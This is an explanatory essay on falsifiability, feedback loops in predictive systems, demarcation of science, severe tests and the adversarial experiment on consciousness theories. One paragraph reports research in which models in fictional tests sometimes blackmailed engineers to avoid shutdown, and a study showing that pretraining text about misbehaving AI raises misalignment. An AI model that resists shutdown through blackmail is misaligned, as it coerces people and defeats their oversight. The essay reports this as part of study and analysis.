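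The simulation assumes that patrols discover crime at its true rate and do not deter it, so its exact figures shouldn't be taken as forecasts for real cities. It also leaves open whether older methods are any better. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared predictive policing in Baltimore with hot spots policing, which uses simpler statistics to send officers to high-crime areas. Both methods produced biased feedback. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was more accurate and less biased on average, but its bias grew faster. In some cases the bias led to over-policing of White neighbourhoods, the reverse of what an earlier study of Oakland had found. A city that replaces predictive software with hot spots policing may therefore still have biased feedback, though the bias would grow more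 slowly.

### Feedback outside simulations

The American property website Zillow publishes an estimated value for individual homes, called the Zestimate. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* used updates to Zillow's algorithm as natural experiments, because they changed the estimates without changing the houses. Listings and sales responded significantly to the new estimates. After a home was listed or sold, Zillow quickly revised its estimates for that home and similar ones. If all buyers and sellers adopted the estimate, it would match every sale price whatever the houses were worth. The study's simulations suggest that the real feedback loop is much weaker and that disturbances to the market fade over time.

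The loop may also do more good than harm. INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025) announced a study by Runshan Fu and colleagues that found benefits for buyers and sellers, especially in low-income neighbourhoods. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* reports average gains of 5.94 percent in buyers' surplus (what a house is worth to them minus what they pay) and 4.36 percent in sellers' profits. But it adds that too low an estimate may reduce the sale price. Anyone who then checked the estimate against that price would underestimate the error.

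Language models are a case closer to Merton's, because they learn from what people have written about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI systems behaving badly or well. More text about bad behaviour made the models misbehave more often in tests, while more text about good behaviour reduced their misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

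*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests with fictional scenarios in which models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The Next Web (2026) quotes researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, as believing that the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiment by Tice and colleagues makes this explanation plausible but does not establish it for Claude, a different model with different training. If the explanation is right, the blackmail is weaker evidence that AI systems develop a drive for self-preservation on their own. The behaviour would still be just as dangerous, just as the depositors in Merton's example really did lose their bank.

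### How to expose the error

A falsifiable theory can still fail in any of these ways. The bank's prediction that 20 percent of borrowers will default is precise, and someone who knew only how they behave at low interest rates would expect it to be wrong, yet it comes true every year. The bank's mistake is to claim also that these people would default at the same rate whatever interest it charged. Low-interest loans could falsify that claim too, but the bank never makes them. The bank would have to depart from its own policy to run a severe test, meaning one that the claim would probably fail if it were false.

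The most direct remedy is to make exceptions at random. If the lender in the table approved 50 of the 1,000 people in the small group at random, about 45 would repay. The model predicts 35, and if its estimate of 70 percent were right, the chance of 45 or more repayments would be less than one in a thousand. When the model turns out to be right, the lender loses money on some bad loans. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) gives this cost as the reason such samples are hard to obtain.

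Randomly chosen exceptions show whether the model is wrong about people it excludes. To find out whether predictions change outcomes, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning the predictions themselves at random. It isn't enough to compare borrowers with good and bad predictions, because the model presumably gave them different predictions for a reason. If the outcome occurs at rates a and b in two randomly assigned groups, their estimate of the number of people needed in each group, at the usual 5 percent significance level, is

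N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

If a bad prediction raises defaults from 20 to 25 percent, N is about 540. If it raises them to only 21 percent, N is about 12,500. A test of either size would detect the effect only about half the time, so a reliable one would need a larger N. A weak influence that builds up through years of retraining could therefore go undetected in any trial that a small lender or hospital could afford.

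Where random predictions would be unethical, an institution can make some decisions without the model. The hospital could continue its old policy for a random half of patients with fast-growing tumours and compare survival. In the illustrative figures, 40 percent would be alive after six months under the old policy and 20 percent under the new one, which would show that using the model harmed patients even though its AUC rose. Forecasters can similarly seal a prediction until the event is over, as Kopec's economist could have done.

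It also helps to check a model against outcomes it cannot influence. A police department could use surveys that ask residents whether they have been victims of crime, instead of counting the crimes its patrols find. Calls from residents are a weaker substitute, because people report crime more readily in some places than in others. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation based on Bogotá in which models trained on victims' reports predicted fewer hotspots in districts where people seldom reported crimes, regardless of how much crime occurred there.

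## Criteria offered in place of simple falsifiability

The bank's forecast was falsifiable but still misled the bank, and falsifiability offers even less protection against claims that are simply false. Larry Laudan argued on these grounds that philosophers should stop trying to separate science from pseudoscience. His critics replied that philosophers can still separate the two if they accept a blurred boundary. Other philosophers have proposed more exact standards based on how a theory came to fit the evidence, how easily it could have failed a test, and which rival it has beaten.

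### Falsifiable nonsense

In *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, Laudan (1983) called Popper's criterion a "toothless wonder". He objected that it counts flat-Earthers, astrologers, water diviners and people who search for the Loch Ness monster as scientists, as long as they name some observation that would change their minds. Anyone who refutes one of their claims also shows that it was falsifiable, and therefore scientific by Popper's criterion.

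Popper never offered falsifiability as a reason to believe a theory. Hansson (2025), in *Demarcating, defining, and diagnosing pseudoscience*, adds that Popper also had a rule about accepting falsification. That rule would exclude people who still believe in a flat Earth, but for their behaviour rather than for the logic of their theory. But Laudan was right that the logical criterion alone doesn't help someone decide whether to trust an astrologer.

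Laudan also rejected the obvious replacements, because he wanted conditions that every science meets and nothing else does. If scientific claims are the well-tested ones, then a carpenter's knowledge that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint counts as science, and a physicist's new conjecture doesn't. Successful surprising predictions don't distinguish science either, because some scientific theories have made many and others hardly any. Laudan found no conditions that worked, and proposed dropping the word "pseudoscience" and asking how good the evidence for each claim is.

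### Blurred boundaries

Boudry (2013), in *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error*, replies that Laudan confused two tasks: separating science from other respectable kinds of knowledge, and separating claims that deserve belief from counterfeits. The mitre joint is a problem only for someone who wants to keep carpentry out of science, and Boudry thinks doing so hardly matters. To exclude the flat-Earth theory, he would also require a theory to have survived repeated attempts to falsify it. This requirement works for deciding whether to believe a theory but not whether to investigate it, since a new hypothesis cannot meet it before being tested. The requirement is also close to Laudan's own advice to look at the evidence.

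In *The Demarcation Problem*, Pigliucci (2013) argues that looking for conditions that all sciences meet was a mistake. He compares science with games, which resemble one another without all having, say, a winner. He grades fields by how much evidence supports them and how well developed their theory is. Particle physics rates high on both measures, and astrology rates low. Many social sciences have plenty of evidence but little theory, while superstring physics has sophisticated mathematics but no new evidence. Because Pigliucci places the fields by judgement and expects any good criterion to agree with most of what scientists already think, his scheme describes their opinions better than it justifies them.

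Hansson blames the metaphor of demarcation for the search for a simple test. Anyone can see which side of a border fence they are on, but it may take a specialist to diagnose a bacterial disease, even though the disease is simple to define. He wants philosophers to define pseudoscience and experts in each field to diagnose it. Under his 2013 definition, a statement is pseudoscientific if it concerns a matter within the domain of science, is too unreliable to trust at all, and belongs to a doctrine whose main proponents present it as the most reliable knowledge on its subject. Leaving the diagnosis to experts works for astrology, which astronomers can judge from outside. It works less well when the recognised experts defend the disputed theory, as many psychoanalysts did.

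Other philosophers use lists of warning signs, such as handpicked examples and experiments that nobody else can repeat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) mentions a survey that collected 70 criteria from 21 such lists. *Demarcation without Dogmas* (Hirvonen and Karisto, 2022) suggested weighting each criterion and setting a limit for the total, but nobody has a principled way of choosing the weights.

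In *A Contextualist Solution to the Demarcation Problem*, Sartenaer (2024) starts from the idea that the standard for knowing something depends on the context. "The Earth is spherical" is true enough in conversation but false at a conference of geophysicists, who care that the planet is slightly flattened. On this view, science is a context with an unusually high standard, because scientists must use evidence to rule out a great many ways of being wrong. But they only have to rule out those compatible with what their community takes for granted at the time, so a community that takes too much for granted could meet the standard easily.

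### Prediction and accommodation

If the evidence is what matters, we also need to know how much a particular success should count. Falsificationism offers little guidance on this. Norton (2024) points out in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* that when sceptics attacked evolutionary biology and climate science, scientific bodies defended both fields by arguing inductively from the evidence. Many philosophers think a theory gains more support from predicting a result than from accommodating one, but they have disagreed about how to tell the two apart.

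Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, trace the history of the distinction. They attribute to Lakatos a test based on time, in which a result is novel if nobody knew it when the theory was constructed. (Lakatos's own definition was looser and admitted some known facts.) On the test based on time, Mercury's orbit could not count as a successful prediction of general relativity, because astronomers already knew of the discrepancy, even though Einstein had not adjusted his theory to fit it. In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed asking instead whether the theorist had built the theory to fit the result. Roger White's definitions of 2003 follow the same approach. If a theory T entails a datum D, and D is true, then:

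- T accommodates D if its author constructed T exactly to entail D.
- T predicts D if its author did not construct T to entail D.

Mercury's orbit counts as a prediction on White's definition because Einstein did not design his 1915 theory to yield the known advance of 43 arcseconds per century. It is not a perfectly clear case, though, because the known figure had helped to eliminate the 1913 version of the theory. That version gave an advance of only 18 arcseconds, which Einstein later listed among his reasons for abandoning it.

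The philosopher Patrick Maher used coin tosses to illustrate why predicting results might count for more than fitting known ones. Suppose that a woman correctly predicts 20 tosses in a row, while a man writes down the same results after seeing them. Both then forecast the next toss. Luck alone would produce 20 correct predictions about once in a million attempts. If there was a one in a thousand chance beforehand that she had a reliable method, the chance is now about 99.9 percent. The man could have written his list without any method, so his forecast is little better than a guess. White similarly argues that a theory's fit with a result is a sign that the theorist's way of choosing theories is reliable, unless she set out to fit that result, which would be enough to explain the fit.

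John Stuart Mill took the opposite view in his nineteenth-century dispute with William Whewell. The logical relation between a theory and a result does not depend on which came first. If two physicists arrive at the same equations, one before seeing the data and the other after, it would be odd to say that the data support the second physicist's equations less. Maher's example does not refute this, because nobody in it can inspect the woman's method. If she revealed that she was controlling the coin with a magnet, other people could examine the magnet and rely less on her record. Prediction is therefore valuable mainly as a sign that the theorist has not tailored the theory to the data. Prediction adds little where people can check this directly, as with Einstein's formula for Mercury.

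### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo's account of severity concerns the test a theory has passed, whatever the theory's history. In her definition, a hypothesis H passes a severe test with data x if both of these conditions hold:

- The data x fit H.
- If H were false, the test would very probably have produced data that fit H less well than x does.

Suppose a shop wants to know whether fewer than 5 percent of the bulbs in a large delivery are faulty. An assistant tests 10 bulbs and finds no faults. The result fits the hypothesis, but if 5 percent were faulty, the test would have had only about a 40 percent chance of finding a fault (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so it was not severe. If the assistant tests 100 bulbs and finds no faults, the hypothesis has passed a severe test, because the chance of finding at least one fault would have been 99.4 percent if 5 percent were faulty, and higher if more were.

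Severity also depends on what the tester would have done if the results had been different. Suppose the supplier tests five samples of 10 bulbs and reports only the best one. If 5 percent of the bulbs are faulty, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one sample has no faulty bulbs. The shop receives the same report of 10 good bulbs as before, but it is now almost worthless as evidence.

Preregistration can prevent this. Researchers publish their hypothesis, the data they will collect and how they will analyze it before they see any results, so readers can work out how likely an undeserved success was. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 did.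 Other changes may have contributed, such as better standard treatment for the comparison groups. Preregistration doesn't make a weak test severe, since the shop could announce in advance that it will test only 10 bulbs. A test that wasn't preregistered can still be useful if the theory left researchers no choices to make.

Severity is harder to calculate for a broad theory than for a claim about a box of bulbs, because nobody knows all the ways the theory could be false. The best photographic plates from the 1919 eclipse severely tested the claim that starlight bends by more than the Newtonian amount, but not the whole of general relativity, because another theory of gravity might predict the same bending. Mayo accepts this, and holds that a test supports only those claims whose errors it would probably have revealed.

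### Testing against a rival

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober argues that scientists can test a hypothesis only against another hypothesis. If a coin is fair, any particular sequence of 100 heads and tails is exactly as improbable as 100 heads in a row. If improbability were enough to reject a hypothesis, every possible sequence would refute the claim that the coin is fair. A run of 100 heads counts against fairness because a two-headed coin would make it certain. On Sober's view, an observation O favours H₁ over H₂ if

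P(O | H₁) > P(O | H₂)

These probabilities usually depend on auxiliary hypotheses. Sober requires scientists to have good reason to believe the auxiliaries without already assuming that H₁, H₂ or O is true. His main objection to intelligent design, the claim that an intelligent being designed living things, is that it fails this requirement. Its defenders can make the human eye certain under their theory by assuming that the designer wanted exactly such an eye, but their only reason for the assumption is the eye itself. Without independent evidence of the designer's aims, nobody can say how probable the eye is if someone designed it, so nobody can use the eye to compare design with evolution.

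According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Rothbart held that a new theory should be tested only if it accounts for its rival's explanatory successes and has testable implications that conflict with the rival's.

A drawback of Sober's approach is that evidence can favour a hypothesis that isn't credible. After any 100 tosses, someone can propose that the coin was bound to land in exactly that sequence. This hypothesis makes the result certain, so the evidence favours it enormously over the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Sober accepts this, but holds that evidence can favour a hypothesis without making it probable. A Bayesian would add that the hypothesis had a tiny prior probability, since someone could have invented one like it for every other sequence. Mayo would reject it because its author would have found a perfect fit whatever the result.

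### Theories, tests and people

These criteria apply to different things, so a critic who uses one of them has not necessarily answered a defender who uses another.

| Criterion | What it judges | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | The theory | Does it rule out any possible observation? |
| Prediction, not accommodation | How the theorist built the theory | Did its author design it to fit this result? |
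| Severity | The test | Would the theory probably have done worse if it were false? |
| Contrastive testing | The test | Do the rivals give the result different probabilities, on independently supported assumptions? |
| Preregistration | The testers' conduct | Did they fix their methods before seeing the data? |
| Accepting failures | The defenders' conduct | Do they answer contrary evidence or evade it? |

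Laudan complained that people who call creationism unfalsifiable confuse the doctrine with its proponents. The claim that the Earth is about 6,000 years old is falsifiable and has failed severe tests, so the problem is how its defenders respond to those failures. Boudry doubts that psychoanalysis can be separated from its defenders' habits. The same doubt applies to other vague doctrines, but not to the claim about the Earth's age.

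How people defend a theory still matters, even though it can't make the theory true or false. Boudry (2020), in *Diagnosing Pseudoscience*, came to regard the old demarcation problem as a dead end, but he still wants to keep the word "pseudoscience". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to keep it. A palaeontologist who mistakes a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's will probably listen to colleagues who explain the error, whereas a typical creationist will avoid the crucial arguments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* highlights another approach, which treats pseudoscience as "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning talk by people who don't care whether it is true. That description doesn't fit sincere believers, who may care a great deal.

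### The multiverse

Physicists disagree about whether the multiverse hypothesis is scientific. The hypothesis is that there are many regions beyond the one astronomers can observe, perhaps with different constants of nature. Many cosmologists think it follows from eternal inflation, a theory in which space expands rapidly without end and regions like ours keep forming within it. In a 2014 comment in *Nature*, George Ellis and Joe Silk objected that nobody can observe these other regions, and that exempting such theories from testing would damage science. They wanted defenders to say what evidence would persuade them to give up the theory.

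The physicist Sean Carroll rejects falsifiability as a requirement. Šekrst (2026), in *Astrobiology and the Transformation of Scientific Epistemology*, summarises his view that scientists often rely on indirect evidence, and that a theory can be justified by fitting into a successful larger framework. This is reasonable for the multiverse if the framework implies it. Evidence for elliptical orbits doesn't support a belief in undetectable spirits that someone has added to the theory of the planets' motion. Some versions of inflation do not continue forever, so evidence for inflation in general is only weak evidence for a multiverse.

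Eternal inflation has a potential falsifier. Alan Guth and Yasunori Nomura argued in 2012 that astronomers would have to reject it, in its current form, if they found that space curves like the surface of a sphere by more than a very small amount. But finding no such curvature is not a severe test, because a single universe could be just as flat.

The best candidate for a successful prediction is about the cosmological constant, the energy density of empty space. Rough estimates from quantum theory made it up to 10¹²⁰ times larger than observations allowed. In 1987 Steven Weinberg calculated that galaxies could not have formed if it were more than several hundred times the present density of matter. If the constant varies between universes, observers should find a value below this limit, but probably not zero. In 1998 astronomers found evidence that it is not zero, and its value is roughly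 twice the density of matter.

Weinberg did not build his argument to fit this result, so it counts as a prediction by both Lakatos's test and White's. But the upper limit tests nothing, since observers must find a value below it even if theirs is the only universe. The constant's nonzero value favours the multiverse over the hypothesis, popular at the time, that some unknown law makes the constant exactly zero, but it doesn't clearly favour the multiverse over a single universe with a small, unexplained constant. To compare those two, physicists would need to know how common each value is among universes. Weinberg and two colleagues later assumed that all values in the relevant range are equally common, and found that 5 to 12 percent of observers would see a value as small as ours. They had theoretical reasons for the assumption, but nobody can check it by observing other universes. Weinberg's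 prediction therefore succeeded, but it supports the multiverse only modestly.

The philosopher Richard Dawid argues that theories can also gain support without new observations. He developed the argument mainly for string theory. In his view, a theory gains support if physicists have searched hard for alternatives and found none, if it explains things it was not designed to explain, and if earlier theories in the same tradition later passed their tests. The argument from missing alternatives is valid in Bayesian terms, but its effect may be small. Suppose a theory has a 50 percent chance of being true if the problem has few possible solutions and a 10 percent chance if it has many, and that both cases are equally likely. Its probability is then 30 percent. If physicists would fail to find an alternative 80 percent of the time when there are few solutions and 40 percent of the time when there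 are many, their failure raises the theory's probability to about 37 percent.

The physicist Carlo Rovelli objects to calling this "confirmation", because most scientists take the word to mean that a theory is well established, not just slightly more probable. The argument also depends on how good physicists are at thinking of alternatives. In 1900, more than two centuries after Newton published his law of gravity, they had no convincing alternative to it, but Einstein published one in 1915.

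## A test designed to prevent excuses: rival theories of consciousness

Ellis and Silk wanted defenders of the multiverse to name the evidence that would make them give it up. Supporters of two rival theories of consciousness have done something similar. Before a large experiment, they agreed which results would count against each theory, so that neither side could easily explain away a failure. At least one important prediction of each theory failed, and both sides found reasons to keep their theory. Some of these reasons are better because they lead to new experiments.

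### Two theories and an agreement

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory in 2004. It identifies consciousness with a system's integrated information. The Conversation's *Nobody knows how consciousness works* describes this roughly as the information the whole system has beyond that of its parts. The measure of integrated information is called phi, and Tononi and his colleagues expect it to be highest towards the back of the human brain, where neurons form dense, grid-like connections.

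According to global neuronal workspace theory, whose best-known defender is Stanislas Dehaene, people become conscious of something when information about it spreads to many areas of the brain at once. A sudden burst of activity, called ignition, starts the spread. The theory gives a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

Tononi and Dehaene signed the experiment's plan, which Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. The Cogitate Consortium, a group of researchers committed to neither theory, collected and analysed the data. The results appeared in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, by Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025).

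The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes while watching for a few target images. Each image was easy to see and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity in three ways:

- Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), with 120 people, tracks blood oxygen. It shows well where activity occurs but not exactly when.
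- Magnetoencephalography (MEG), with 102 people, measures the brain's magnetic fields. Its timing is precise, but signals from one area can appear to come from another.
- Intracranial electrodes, in 34 patients with epilepsy, record from inside the skull. They are precise in both time and place but cover only parts of the brain.

Using three methods made it harder to blame a failed prediction on the weaknesses of any one. For fMRI and MEG, the researchers also used a third of the usable data to settle how they would do the analysis, then tested the predictions on the rest.

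### What the experiment found

| Theory | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | The back of the brain carries the most information about what people see | Succeeded |
| Integrated information | Activity there lasts as long as the image does | Met the agreed criteria, but information about orientation faded |
| Integrated information | Visual areas there stay synchronised while the image lasts | Failed |
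| Global workspace | The prefrontal cortex carries information about an image's category and orientation | Succeeded for category, mostly failed for orientation |
| Global workspace | Prefrontal ignition occurs when the image appears and again when it disappears | Occurred only when the image appeared |
| Global workspace | The prefrontal cortex briefly synchronises with areas that respond to faces or objects | Failed on the preregistered measure, succeeded on one added later |

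Integrated information theory's most serious failure was its supporters' prediction that areas specialised for faces or objects would stay synchronised with the earliest visual areas in the gamma band, a range of fast rhythms, for as long as the image was visible. Ferrante and colleagues found only brief synchronisation at lower frequencies, most of which was a direct response to the image appearing. But only 12 intracranial electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The intracranial data were only about 1 to 5 times as probable without the predicted synchronisation as with it, which is weak evidence that it was absent.

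The workspace theory's main failure is harder to attribute to poor measurement. On this theory, the prefrontal cortex can be quiet while someone keeps seeing the same image, but a second ignition should occur when a blank screen replaces it. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, though many responded strongly when the image appeared, and the same analysis found the pattern at 10 electrodes in visual areas. An exploratory analysis found one prefrontal electrode with bursts both when the image appeared and when it disappeared, but they came earlier than predicted.

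The orientation results were also a problem for the theory. Using intracranial recordings from the back of the brain, averaged over groups of trials, a computer could identify which way a face was pointing about 95 percent of the time. With prefrontal recordings, it did no better than chance. With MEG, accuracy for the prefrontal cortex was 35 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing, and even that small difference may have come from signals leaking in from elsewhere.

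The successes in the table are weaker evidence than they appear. Dehaene objected that any physiologist would have expected visual areas to respond for as long as an image is visible, since visual neurons respond selectively even under general anaesthesia. So that prediction was not a severe test of integrated information theory. The workspace theory's success with synchronisation is also weak evidence, because the researchers added the second measure after finding nothing with the preregistered one. They had a reason, since the original measure is sensitive to noise, but the later result still needs a fresh test.

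The experiment tested proposals about where and when the brain carries out the processes each theory describes, not the mathematical core of either theory. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged that supporters could therefore change those proposals and keep the core, much as Lakatos described scientists changing a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions. The agreement specified what would count as a failed prediction, but not how much a failure should reduce confidence in the core.

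### How the supporters answered

Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Tononi, who support integrated information theory, accepted that the synchronisation prediction had failed but thought this was quite possibly because there were too few electrodes. They also objected that the researchers had relaxed the preregistered rule for choosing electrodes, although Ferrante and colleagues reported similar results when they included only active electrodes. If poor coverage was the problem, recordings with many more electrodes in the earliest visual areas should show sustained synchronisation. If they don't, a shortage of electrodes can no longer explain the failed prediction.

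Their suggestion that they had predicted the wrong frequency is weaker. They pointed to the synchronisation at 2 to 25 cycles per second, but it lasted only about three quarters of a second, and they had predicted it would last as long as the image. To make this a new prediction, they would have to name a frequency range in advance and expect synchronisation there throughout the experience. Otherwise they could move to another range after each failure.

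They had a more specific explanation for why information about orientation faded. Small eye movements become more frequent about half a second after an image appears and shift the image onto different neurons in the early visual areas. The experimenters tracked participants' eyes, so someone could check whether the information lasts longer on trials with fewer of these movements.

Dehaene defended the workspace theory by suggesting that participants noticed each image briefly and then thought about something else, so they never consciously registered its disappearance. This is plausible because the images were repetitive and their disappearance didn't matter to the task. A surprise memory test in a separate experiment had confirmed that people were conscious of such images, but not for how long.

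If the theory's defenders could treat missing ignition as evidence that people had stopped being conscious of the image, no recording could count against the theory. Dehaene avoided this by proposing to measure awareness separately, by asking participants how long they had kept the image in mind. His explanation fails if people report noticing the image disappear but show no prefrontal ignition when it does.

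He also proposed making the disappearance more interesting, for example by having the object move behind a screen. That experiment would be less decisive, because any ignition might reflect attention or the demands of the task, which the original design was meant to separate from consciousness.

Dehaene's other explanation was that prefrontal neurons with different preferences are closely mixed, so large electrodes and scanners blur their signals. This could explain the missing information about orientation, and recordings from single neurons can test it. It explains the missing second ignition less well, since the same electrodes easily detected the first. Dehaene considered the positive results more important than the negative ones. But if a second ignition would have supported the theory, its absence must lower confidence in the theory at least somewhat. In a 2026 lecture, *La “distillation”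 des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene still presented ignition as a key prediction. That is reasonable for the ignition that occurs when an image appears, since the experiment found it, but the absence of the second ignition remains unexplained.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a commentary on the experiment, argues that the experiment's more important lesson concerns the measurements, not the theories. This fits the replies, most of which blame the measurements or the task. Some of the necessary tests are under way in animals, where researchers can record from single neurons and interfere with brain activity. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan experiments on monkeys and mice. Their co-authors include Koch, Tononi and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop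 the workspace theory. Animals can't describe what they experience, so supporters who dislike the results will have one more assumption to dispute.

### A dilemma for every theory

The Cogitate researchers had to assume that they knew what participants were experiencing. Kleiner and Hoel (2020) argue in *Falsification and consciousness* that this kind of assumption causes trouble for almost every theory of consciousness. A test compares two things. The theory predicts an experience from data about the inside of a system, such as a brain scan, and the experimenter infers an experience from what the system reports or does. If o is all the data from one trial, the theory fails when

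inf(o) ∉ pred(o)

Here inf(o) is the experience the experimenter infers, and pred(o) is the set of experiences the theory allows. Suppose that the internal data can vary while the reports stay the same. Kleiner and Hoel then reason as follows:

1. Take any system whose report agrees with the theory's prediction.
2. The theory must make an incompatible prediction for some other internal data, or it would give the same answer about everything.
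3. Because the internal data can vary independently, some possible system has those other data but gives the same report.
4. The experimenter infers the same experience from both reports, so the theory's prediction conflicts with the inference for at least one of the two systems.

They call this the substitution argument. An earlier version, by Adrien Doerig and colleagues, targeted theories that tie consciousness to a system's causal structure, such as integrated information theory. Engineers can "unfold" an artificial neural network with feedback loops into one without loops that gives the same outputs. Integrated information theory assigns the original a positive phi and the copy a phi of zero, so it implies that only the original could be conscious, even though both report the same things. Because such a substitution exists for every report, Kleiner and Hoel conclude that either the theory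 is already false or no report reliably indicates experience in every system that could give it.

A theory can avoid refutation by making its predictions depend entirely on the reports. If consciousness is defined as the ability to report something, predictions and reports agree by definition, so no experiment could refute the theory. In formal terms, the internal data are a function of the report data in every conceivable result, so anyone who knows which reports are possible can judge the theory without doing the experiment. Kleiner and Hoel prove that such a theory is either already falsified or unfalsifiable. They think this arguably applies to global workspace theory. It may apply to a version that equates consciousness with whatever a person can report, but not to the version that Dehaene defended, because that version predicted a second ignition and the prediction failed.

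The most natural reply is that experimenters need to trust only human reports. People have good reason to think that other people who say they see a face are having an experience like their own. They have much less reason to trust a machine built to give the same answers, so a conflict between the theory and the machine's reports need not refute the theory. Duhem's point applies again, because the conflict shows only that either the theory or the inference from the machine's reports to its experience is wrong.

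Kleiner and Hoel answer that this would mean ignoring the behaviour of other animals, even an octopus that acted as if it were in pain when a theory predicted none. They add that the internal data might vary independently of reports in human brains too, for example under magnetic stimulation. The first point is a good reason not to ignore all other species, but researchers can give an octopus's behaviour some weight without giving a machine's output the same weight. The second supports the reply more than it weakens it, because if stimulation changed what a theory predicted while people's reports stayed the same, that would be an ordinary experimental refutation. Until someone finds such a case, the theory is at risk but not refuted. Reports and brain activity can also be linked by how brains work rather than by definition, and neither of Kleiner and Hoel's theorems covers that middle case.

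Ganesh (2020) replies differently in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, arguing that no substitutions exist for a broad class of functionalist theories, which define mental states by what they do. If a theory treats two systems alike whenever they perform the same function, swapping one for the other does not change its prediction. But if "function" means only the relation between inputs and outputs, perhaps no report could contradict the theory. Hoel presses this point in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), arguing that a functionalist theory is open to substitution if it distinguishes between two programs with the same inputs and outputs, and trivial if its predictions follow entirely from the outputs. Functionalists could still argue that experimenters should not trust both programs' outputs equally, so Hoel's argument here is no stronger than the original one.

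### The charge of pseudoscience

In 2023, more than 100 academics signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. The Conversation described the resulting quarrel as unprecedented in the field. Critics have long objected that the theory implies consciousness is extremely widespread. For example, some simple grid-like networks have a high phi, but few people would think they are conscious. Kleiner and Hoel reply that a strange prediction doesn't refute a theory unless there is something to check it against.

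The theory's defenders could already point to the experiment when critics said nobody could test it. *Integrated Information Theory of consciousness slammed as ‘pseudoscience’*, a news story in *Nature*, quoted one response to the letter: "we managed to falsify one of its predictions". The critics made their case again in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025, when *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?*, by Klincewicz and Cheng (2025) and their co-signatories, argued that the theory is unscientific because its core claims are untestable even in principle. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assessed the accusation in the same journal and looked for constructive lessons in the dispute.

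The two sides were partly talking about different claims. The failed prediction concerned synchronisation in the visual cortex, and the theory's supporters had linked it to phi by a plausible conjecture, not a calculation, so its failure doesn't show that the theory's core is testable. It isn't unusual for a theory's core to need further assumptions before it yields predictions. Newton's laws needed them too, but astronomers could calculate what the laws and assumptions together implied for a planet's position. Supporters of integrated information theory would have a much better answer if they could calculate phi, or a good approximation to it, for part of a real brain and derive a prediction that rival theories don't share.

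"Pseudoscience" is a poor description of how the theory's supporters behaved, since they agreed to the criteria in advance, acknowledged the failed prediction and helped to plan further tests. The critics have a stronger case against particular claims. The theory implies that an unfolded copy of a conscious network would experience nothing, and no experiment that relies on reports could check this, because the copy would give the same reports as the original. Evidence for the rest of the theory could still be a reason to believe this claim, but only if that evidence supported the mathematics of phi and not just the view that consciousness depends on the back of the brain.

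## Can someone who knows nothing produce a theory that passes the test?

The supporters of the two consciousness theories agreed beforehand which results would count against them, and they evidently believed what they proposed. Someone who only wants an expert's pay or reputation could accept similar terms for a theory he has made up. In *Falsifiability* (2011), the economists Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni proved that demanding a falsifiable theory would not keep such people away, however large the penalty for a refuted theory. Other arrangements do better, but each depends on a further assumption about the experts or the world.

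### An urn with ten colours

A tester, Alice, cannot work out the probabilities of future events. Bob offers her a theory. He may know the true probabilities or nothing at all, and Alice can't tell which. She follows Popper and accepts only a falsifiable theory, one that rules out some possible observation. She pays Bob a reward worth u to him, and if an observation contradicts the theory, he pays a fine that costs him d. He ends up with u if the theory is not contradicted, u − d if it is, and nothing if he declines these terms.

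Suppose Alice is about to draw one ball from an urn, and the ball could be any of ten colours. An informed Bob has looked inside. To be falsifiable, his theory must declare at least one colour impossible, even if he saw all ten. He risks little by ruling out the rarest colour, which has at most a 1 in 10 chance of being drawn. If u is 1 and d is 8, his expected payoff is at least 1 − 8/10 = 0.2, so he accepts.

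Olszewski and Sandroni assume that an ignorant Bob is extremely cautious and judges every plan by the worst that could happen. If he had to settle on one colour, the fine would deter him. He might declare green impossible, for example, when the urn contains nothing but green balls, which would leave him with −7. But he accepts too, because he can pick the colour at random. Whichever ball Alice draws, there is only a 1 in 10 chance that he named its colour, so he expects 0.2 whatever the urn contains.

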